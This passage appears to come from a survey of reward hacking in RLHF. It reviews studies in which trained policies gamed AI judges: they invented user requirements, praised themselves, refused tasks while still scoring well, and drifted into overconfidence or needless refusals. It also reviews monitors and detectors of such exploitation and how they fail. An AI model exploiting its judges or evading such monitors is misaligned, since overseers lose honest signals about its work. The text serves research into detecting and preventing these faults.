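These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for length and formatting. Without it, the pairwise policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, well ahead of o3. The pairwise policy used a somewhat different trick, restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and prefer the answer that met them. The policies trained from Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so reasoning judges do not always lead to tricks that work this widely.

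The gold judge failed to detect the problem partly because it was not fully independent. It had supplied the scores and reasoning from which the training judges learned. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the training and gold judges' scores diverged again. They also diverged more when the training judges had learned from much shorter reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that an effective reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. The result also fits a less welcome explanation, that the training judges learned the gold judge's blind spots by imitating it, so a policy that exploits one judge exploits both. This cannot fully explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, since no judge had learned from its reasoning.

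Checking the judges before using them for training would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14-billion-parameter ordinary judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained without the gold judge's reasoning, scored 85.1, but the policies trained against it showed the usual divergence.

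### How independent are different judges?

If one held-out judge might share the blind spot, the obvious remedy is to use several from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their majority answer as the truth. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

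k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

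Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the judges choose between two answers. That task is closer to what a held-out judge does.

Judges can share errors simply because they have learned the same falsehoods. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Developers usually use a held-out judge in this way, to grade a policy weaker than the judge. The paper recommends measuring each judge's errors on each model against known answers.

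A different type of judge may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of judges called decision models, and found that the two types made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more expensive models. The cause is not clear from the data. It could be shared training, or the human labels may have followed conventions that nobody had told the judges about.

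Even good models kept out of training can miss the problem if they judge with the same instructions as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three models to compare the original model's answers to medical questions with those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. When the panel used the training rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

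About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. The panel may have preferred the original partly because its answers were shorter, but the trained policy also made more incorrect claims. A developer should therefore keep the judge's instructions out of training as well as the judge model, because a second judge using the training rubric mostly shows that the policy has learned that rubric.

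### Planting a known bias

In most experiments, nobody knows exactly which errors the training judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the error themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a planted feature. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on the combined score, while the researchers tracked the rubric score separately. In the notation above, the bonus is t, and h is zero.

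They planted four biases, in favour of particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each bias in one run on general instructions and one on health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never adopted blessings in the instruction task or the fixed format in the health task, perhaps because it rarely produced them there by chance.

| Planted bias and task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio in early answers | Best detector's estimate |
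|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings, health | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. A likely reason is that training spreads a feature early if good answers tend to have it. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, so it took much longer to spread. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have approved both self-praise runs.

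The researchers also tested whether an AI system could find the starting point from the training logs. It received the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the separate rubric score or any hint of the bias. The best detector was an agent that compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed and then searched for the step where the change began to spread quickly. It detected all six cases and placed the starting point within 16 steps in five of them. The exception was the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its starting point could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the definition.

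Two simpler monitors, which examined each step on its own, missed three of the six cases. One of them could see the scores, but this did not help. A single answer that praises itself may look like a quirk, and a monitor can only tell that self-praise is becoming more common by comparing the answer with earlier ones. The comparison of monitors covers only runs in which the policy exploited a single bias, so it does not measure false alarms or show how the agent would cope with several biases at once.

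The rubric score in this experiment is a clean reference only for the planted bias, because Qwen3.5-27B presumably has biases of its own that affect both curves.

### When a simulator supplies the truth

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, did without a gold judge by studying simulated robots. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The reward model, Robometer, saw only camera images and the instruction, while the simulator recorded which drawer had moved. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

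| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer would have passed both of the usual checks. The success rate rose during training, and before training Robometer had scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. Most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, and these easy cases made the reward model look accurate.

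RoboReward would have been a poor held-out judge for Robometer, since it gave wrong-drawer openings the same average score as successes, 0.95. The success rate came from the simulator and contained no errors, but it did not reveal the problem because it was a single average, which can improve while a fault spreads. Likewise, on a real robot, successes rose after training on Robometer, but wrong-drawer openings also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

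The reason is the reweighting by e^(r/β) that comes with a KL penalty, as in the earlier example of the rare answer. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. In a simplified case where every attempt gets its group's average score and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%, while the other failures fall from 69% to 47%. For the wrong drawer to become more common, it only has to score better than the average attempt, not better than the right drawer. Similarly, hospital summaries with the reassuring clause could become more common without outscoring the honest ones, if they outscore the many clumsy summaries that the policy writes at first.

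This suggests a check that a developer can make before training. The untrained policy produces a few hundred outputs, somebody labels those with the fault, and the developer compares the faulty outputs' average score with that of the outputs they would replace. Luo and colleagues found that the check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training. In a cube-stacking study, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of attempts before training and 69% afterwards, as predicted. The check needed at most 512 labelled attempts, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run. However, somebody has to think of the fault first, and the untrained policy has to produce it often enough to measure.

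### Warning signs inside the network

Some researchers look for over-optimisation in the network's internal activity instead of its scores. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that watching the KL divergence is not enough, because a flattering tone, for instance, may add very little to it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, treat each answer as a point in the reward model's internal representation and measure how far the trained policy's answers lie from the cluster of the starting model's answers. An answer counts as an outlier if fewer than about 1% of the starting model's answers would lie as far out, and they treat a rising share of outliers as a warning of over-optimisation. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, examine the policy instead, subtracting the size of the internal state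 leaving its last layer from the size of the state entering it. This difference grew during training and was especially large for answers that exploited the reward model.

In both studies, GPT-4 decided which answers were exploitative. The results therefore show that the internal signs match GPT-4's verdicts, but not that they would appear when a fault fools GPT-4. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) has a similar limitation. Its classifiers, which read a model's internal activity while it writes, were compared with GPT-4o's verdicts. They scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The models had learned from written examples how to exploit rewards, which may leave a clearer trace than a trick the model discovers for itself. The failure of Wen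 and colleagues' probe also suggests this.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that requires no other model. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The more of the rubric the policy has learned, the smaller the difference between the two likelihoods. In all four of their main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. When the weaker judge was used for training, its own score gave no such signal. But the measure tracks only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

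### Reading the answers and checking the facts

Liu and colleagues found the invented rules by reading the answers, after two capable AI judges had missed them. Even a small sample is therefore worth reading, particularly after a sudden rise in scores like the one in their experiment. Reading works best when the fault is visible in the answer. A reader who sees only the hospital summary will not notice that the infection figures are missing, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators often accepted wrong answers even with the passage in front of them.

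Tasks with checkable answers can reveal damage that an AI judge misses. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested their policies on IFBench, whose instructions a program can verify. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for one trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, at 10.5% against 8.5%. Its score did fall on another benchmark of open-ended writing, so open-ended tasks were still of some use. Checkable tasks can also miss faults, since a policy could follow every verifiable instruction and still write misleading summaries.

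### What agreement and disagreement prove

When the two judges' scores diverge during training, the answers have changed in a way that the judges rate differently, but this does not prove which judge is wrong. The held-out judge might underrate a real improvement, for example because the style is unfamiliar. The training judge is more likely to be wrong, though, because training favours answers that it overrates and does not favour answers that the held-out judge misjudges. A developer can find out which judge is wrong by checking the answers on which they disagree most against known facts.

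Agreement between the training judge and the held-out judge is weaker evidence than disagreement. If both scores rise, the policy is probably not relying on errors that only the training judge makes. It may have improved, or it may be exploiting an error that both judges share. It may also have improved on average while one particular fault became more common.

Kohli's figure of 90.9% for unanimous verdicts should not reassure developers much, because nobody had optimised those questions to fool the judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the training judge and the gold judge both gave very high scores to a policy that refused to do its tasks. Adding more judges helps little if they share the same information and habits. For the hospital summaries, a verdict from one reader with page 31 open would be better evidence than verdicts from nine more AI judges given only the first ten pages.

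## What do length and style controls correct, and what do they miss?

A developer who already knows about a bias can correct for it without using a second judge to find it. If long answers win too often, the developer can estimate how much length adds to a verdict and subtract that amount. Leaderboards do this to rank models more fairly. Developers also correct reward models this way before training, which is riskier because the policy then optimises the corrected score and may exploit any bias that remains.

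### Surface features that raise a score

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a standard reward-model benchmark. It mostly used questions with known answers, so it could hold correctness fixed and change only the presentation.

One test for length bias used three answers, written by a language model, to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. The oldest model, built on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually picked the padded correct one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias: they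 were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such a score is rewarded for removing a hedge even if the error remains, so readers lose a warning of where an error is likely.

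The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also shifted results, by between 2% and 28% depending on the position of the correct option. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option.

The last bias, for or against the style of particular language models, is harder to see. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues compared the probability assigned by each of ten language models with the median of the other nine. This measures how much an answer reads like the work of one model. The correlation with the reward was weak on average, at about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Squared, these correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. Style may not be the whole cause, since good answers could resemble the output of good models.

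The best-known test for formatting is RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies the length and formatting of both. In the easy version the correct answer has the more attractive style, in the normal version the styles match, and in the hard version the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the top model in the benchmark's original ranking scored 89.0% on the easy pairs, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. Its average was a respectable 70.1%, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the more attractive style.

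Reward models can also favour features that nobody would think to list as likely biases, such as triple spaces between words. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, in which answers were rewritten without changing their length. The model favoured 10 of 17 suspect features that a stronger AI judge disliked, including triple spaces and invented quotations from named officials.

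### Why length can't simply be removed

Researchers have studied length bias more than any other, but a preference for longer answers is not purely a bias. An AI annotator told to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of Arena's human votes, according to work that Lamparth and colleagues review. Some of those voters were presumably impressed by length alone, but others picked the longer answer because it told them more. For example, including the infections in a summary of the hospital report makes it longer.

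Other studies in their review separate the effect of length from that of information to some extent. Reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, but level off beyond roughly 100 tokens, as one would expect if later words add less. Wang and colleagues describe a purer length bias in models that grade reasoning step by step, which give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

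Attempts to remove the effect of length entirely have made results worse. In one experiment, researchers balanced the training comparisons so that long and short answers won equally often. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Another study found that two methods of removing the effect of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

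The second study also tried a compromise, in which the reward model learns from each prompt how much length should count. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy in 37% of comparisons and an uncorrected one in 28%, and the resulting policy's answers were shorter, at 228 tokens instead of 261. This was a single training run, but the approach makes sense because a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a request for a date.

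### Adjusting a win rate

Leaderboards use a regression to estimate what the results would have been if the answers had matched in style. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model, written here with the log-odds of a win, log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds(a beats b) = strength(a) − strength(b) + γ × (style of a − style of b).

Style stands for one or more measured features, and the regression estimates a coefficient γ for each one along with the strengths. The leaderboard then drops the style terms and ranks the models by strength. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares each model with a fixed baseline, has a term for the difference in length. Arena's style control has terms for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and lists.

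Suppose a model beats the baseline 70% of the time. The log-odds of a win are log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If the regression attributes 0.5 of this to the model's longer answers, 0.35 remains, which corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.35)), or about 59%. The model is still better than the baseline, but by less than half as much as it seemed.

These adjustments change rankings considerably. When Arena introduced its control in 2024, small models with heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, dropped, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the control had terms only for length, headings, bold text and lists, so it could not remove the effect of a chatty tone. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emoji and reached second place. The version Meta released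 to the public ranked about thirty places lower when Arena tested it. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

The adjusted figure is also an estimate, since nobody shortened the long answers and had them judged again. The regression assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whatever the extra words contain, and this can penalise informative answers. Suppose that twenty extra words add 0.1 to the log-odds through length alone, and 0.5 in total if they also report a new fact. If half of the longer answers report a new fact, the regression estimates the average effect at 0.3 and subtracts that from all of them, which is 0.2 more than length alone added. The informative answers keep 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the padded ones fall to −0.2 instead of 0.

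Length control can also leave some of the bias in place. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which researchers told one model to write answers of various lengths and changed nothing else. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that range could be legitimate, because the quality of the answers may have changed with their length, but a developer could still raise the score by picking the right length.

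### Correcting the reward model

A fairer leaderboard doesn't stop a policy from learning to pad its answers during training. Preventing this requires changing the reward, most simply by subtracting a fixed penalty for each token. Researchers have also developed several subtler corrections.

ODIN, from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the first and uses the second as the reward. In the original experiments, policies trained this way scored higher than uncorrected ones at the same length. Later attempts by other teams were less successful. In one, ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were about a fifth shorter.

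Calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. It fits a smooth curve of score against length across many answers, then subtracts the curve from the scores. This leaves almost no correlation between score and length across the whole collection. But that is the wrong correlation to remove, because best-of-n and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt.

In an invented example, one prompt asks for a headline and gets answers of 10 and 20 words, which score 5.0 and 6.0. Another asks for a paragraph and gets answers of 110 and 120 words, which score 4.9 and 5.9. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. Yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher, so a policy trained on these scores will learn to write longer answers.

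Fein and colleagues instead intervene inside the reward model. They average its internal states over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They then remove the part of the internal state along this direction before the model computes a score. The method, a linear probe, needs little data and no retraining. For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

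Lamparth and colleagues tested calibration and the probe on the same five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked its favourite, before and after correction. Over the pooled answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it did not help:

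| Average over five reward models | No correction | Calibration | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlation with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| The same, maths problems | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, maths problems | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On AlpacaEval, calibration made three reward models that had favoured longer answers favour shorter ones. On the maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after calibration, and for one of them the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better, raising the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models, but for the fifth the corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones.

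The comparison has two weaknesses. The two papers share several authors, so the probe's own developers ran the test, and they used calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. But the distinction between pooled answers and answers to one prompt doesn't depend on who ran the test, and any developer can check it.

The probe also works for confidence, but only within limits, because confidence, like length, is partly a bias and partly a signal. With the hedging direction removed, every reward model preferred direct answers on questions it could rank correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. But the right amount to remove varied between models. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it got the question right. For one reward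 model, removing the whole confidence direction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because that model's preference for confident answers had carried real information about correctness.

Fein and colleagues could not fix every problem with a single direction. When they tried to remove agreement with the user, the reward models became less inclined to agree with users who were right as well as those who were wrong. The researchers suggest that agreement is entangled with useful signals inside the network.

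*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) corrects for several features together. It retrains the reward model with a penalty on the correlation between the model's scores and each listed feature, such as length or tone. It also requires a wider gap in score when two answers have similar surface features, since only the content can then explain the preference.

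*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the reward model's final layer, which turns the internal state into a score. It prepares a separate edit for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each new set of answers, it identifies the attributes that most influence the scores and applies the matching edits. It does not need labels showing which answers people preferred. Choosing edits for each dataset worked better than using one fixed edit, which suggests that a reward model's biases depend on what it is scoring.

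BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of Arena votes chosen because style favours the rejected answer, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The second gain is larger, but accuracy only reached about chance level, so the edits stopped style from misleading the models but didn't enable them to identify the preferred answer.

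The researchers also trained two policies with GRPO against one of the reward models. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10:

| Policy and reward | Quality | Words per answer | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 274 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 331 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 285 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 3.85 | 301 | 0.06 |
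| Llama 3.2 3B, original reward | 4.02 | 318 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 291 | 0.03 |

The edited reward reduced padding and sycophancy without lowering rated quality. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the policies had a chance to exploit the correction. But it is still limited, because the test used the reward model that had gained most from editing on two of the three benchmarks, and the table has no measure of whether the answers were true or how confident they sounded.

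### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues show why those missing measurements matter. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B against a leading reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs of 600 steps at each setting. They then asked the trained models open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

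| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The length penalty cut answers from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy was wrong more often, expressed more confidence, and gave less useful hints about which answers to trust. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty is responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

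Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when a developer removes one bias from the score and training then exploits another. They explain that models often write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and alternatives. A length penalty lowers the score for this added text, and reward models already score hedged answers lower. Since writing more no longer raises the score, training rewards the policy for sounding certain instead.

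The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports some parts of it better than others. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the heavier one. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. It is not obvious why a slightly more confident tone would make a model answer fewer trivia questions correctly. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the policy to change. The penalty may instead have overcorrected by removing something useful, with the rise in confidence as a side effect.

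The size of the effect is also uncertain. With the heavier penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each of the four runs was tested on a thousand questions, which would give a much narrower interval if the runs had agreed, so accuracy must have fallen much further in some runs than in others. With the lighter penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

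Other work makes it more likely that this pattern is general. Lamparth and colleagues note that Miao, Zhang and colleagues, whose energy-loss study was discussed earlier, trained larger models with a similar length penalty. Those models still got worse late in training, and their remaining fault was excessive caution, including needless refusals. Optimisation pressure may therefore have shifted from length to caution, although that study did not compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

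Length is also linked to sycophancy, at least in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, perhaps because explaining why someone is at fault takes longer. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. In the trivia experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in when a user objected.

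### Why a benchmark cannot rule this out

Developers usually test a correction on a benchmark of fixed answers, checking that reward no longer correlates with length and that the reward model still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.9) that such a test cannot distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark measures every feature and includes the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and identical benchmark results. The cases differ only in the starting policy, which changes the result of training.

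A simplified version of their construction has three features: length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters for true quality, but the original score also gives one point for each standard deviation of length and of confidence. The correction removes the points for length. Suppose the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, each with a variance of 1, and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. By the formula for the best policy, removing the reward for length then lowers average length by 1 and changes the average of every other feature by minus that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy.

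| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers are less confident and more accurate. The reward for length had therefore unintentionally limited confidence and helped accuracy, and removing it ends both effects. The benchmark cannot show this because its answers come from a different source, with their own correlations between length, confidence and accuracy.

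Benchmarks can still be useful even though the theorem establishes that the four cases can look the same. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models and optimised policies against each. The reward models' benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.75 with performance under best-of-n and at 0.61 with performance under reinforcement learning. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose between reward models, but it can't guarantee that a particular correction did no harm.

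With little extra work, a developer can check for the correlations in the table before training, by sampling answers from the policy and measuring how length varies with confidence and accuracy. Luo and colleagues made a similar check on their robots. The check is less reliable when training changes the policy a lot, because the correlations may change too.

Subtracting a bias often changes the spread of the scores as well as their order, and ranking tests also miss this change in spread. A KL penalty reweights answers by e^(r/β), so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. The reward model's accuracy would not change, but the policy would stay closer to where it began. A developer might then credit the correction with an improvement that came from the policy moving less.

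By Theorem 3.10, a developer can tell the four results apart by comparing the policy trained on the original score with the one trained on the corrected score, provided the developer knows the average true quality and the average of every relevant feature for both. This is close to true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the results by those same averages. The theorem is useful in practice because it identifies what to measure and shows that the measurements should be made on the trained policies' answers.

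It also requires a measure of the true quality of open-ended answers, which no developer has. Any substitute can miss the damage, as MMLU did. Averages can also hide changes. If a policy became overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history, its average confidence would stay the same.

### What developers report and what they could report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or doing other harm. In five, true quality appeared to fall in at least one setting. In one of these, adding a length penalty to DPO lowered the win rate of Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen either did not measure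 the correction's effect on a trained policy or did not separate that effect from the effects of other changes.

These numbers reflect the state of the evidence more than the quality of the methods. Nobody had asked for such measurements before, so a method can fail this standard and still work well. Two of the five bad results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own test of calibration and the linear probe, where both methods also had good results with other reward models. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy sounded, although many of them tried to reduce length and reward models are known to favour confidence.

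The reporting they recommend does not require many resources. The developer runs best-of-n or a short round of reinforcement learning twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compares the answers. The developer then reports the changes in at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the scores before and after the correction, and repeats the comparison with a starting model from a different family. If an AI judge rates the answers, its instructions should differ from those used to produce the reward.

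If quality falls, the developer can try applying part of the correction, such as a quarter, half or three-quarters of it. If any of these partial corrections beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed information that the reward model needed, and changing its strength won't help. BiasReducer's table of trained policies partly provides this kind of report. It gives figures for quality, length and sycophancy from two starting models, but none for confidence or correctness.

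Even a complete report can rule out problems only in the features it lists. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". Automated searches, like the one that found triple spaces, can add features to the list, but only those a judge can recognise as faults. The three hospital summaries from the beginning differ in ways that length and style controls miss. The honest one has 18 words, the one that leaves out the infections has 17, and the one with the reassuring clause about patient safety has 19. None has a heading, a list or a hedge. A control for length and style would treat them as practically the same, so whichever one the judge preferred before the adjustment would still rank first after it.

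## How much does a KL penalty help?

Length and style controls work only against biases that somebody has identified, whereas a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, whatever the judge overrates. The rationale is that the judge's scores should be most reliable for answers like those the reference policy already produces.

### The objective and its solution

The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

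average score − β × KL(π, reference policy),

where β is the price of drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation. The reward model scores the finished answer once, while the penalty is spread over its words. For each word, it is β times the log of the word's probability under the new policy minus the log of its probability under the reference policy.

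The best policy is the reweighting by e^(score/β) used in earlier examples:

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(score/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this formula's policy π*. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π and π* are the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the penalty as a way of choosing a target distribution, which training then tries to match.

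Nobody can compute Z for a real model, but it cancels out when we compare two answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states that the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(difference in score/β).

Suppose the reference policy writes the hospital summary with the reassuring clause once in a thousand times, and the judge scores it 4 points above every other summary. Its odds start at 1 to 999:

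| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of concealing summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 55 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 75% | 4.6 |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so a developer who relaxes the penalty a little to get more improvement may turn an occasional fault into a dominant one.

Suppose the reference policy already conceals the infections 20% of the time, and concealing them earns only 1 extra point. At β = 1, the odds of concealment rise from 1:4 to about 2.7:4, and its share of answers from 20% to 40%. The divergence is 0.11, less than it took to bring the rare clause from 0.1% to 5%. In general, a fault with starting share q appears in more than half of the answers once its advantage exceeds β × log((1 − q)/q). The penalty therefore guards against common faults much less than rare ones, since this threshold is 6.9β for a fault that starts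 at one in a thousand but only 1.4β for one that starts at one in five.

The KL penalty even helps preserve common faults that the judge does notice. If the judge scored the concealing summaries 1 point lower instead of higher, they would still make up 8% of the answers at β = 1, because the penalty also discourages moving away from them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, as a result, once a policy is near the optimum of such an objective, making bad outputs any rarer lowers the average return.

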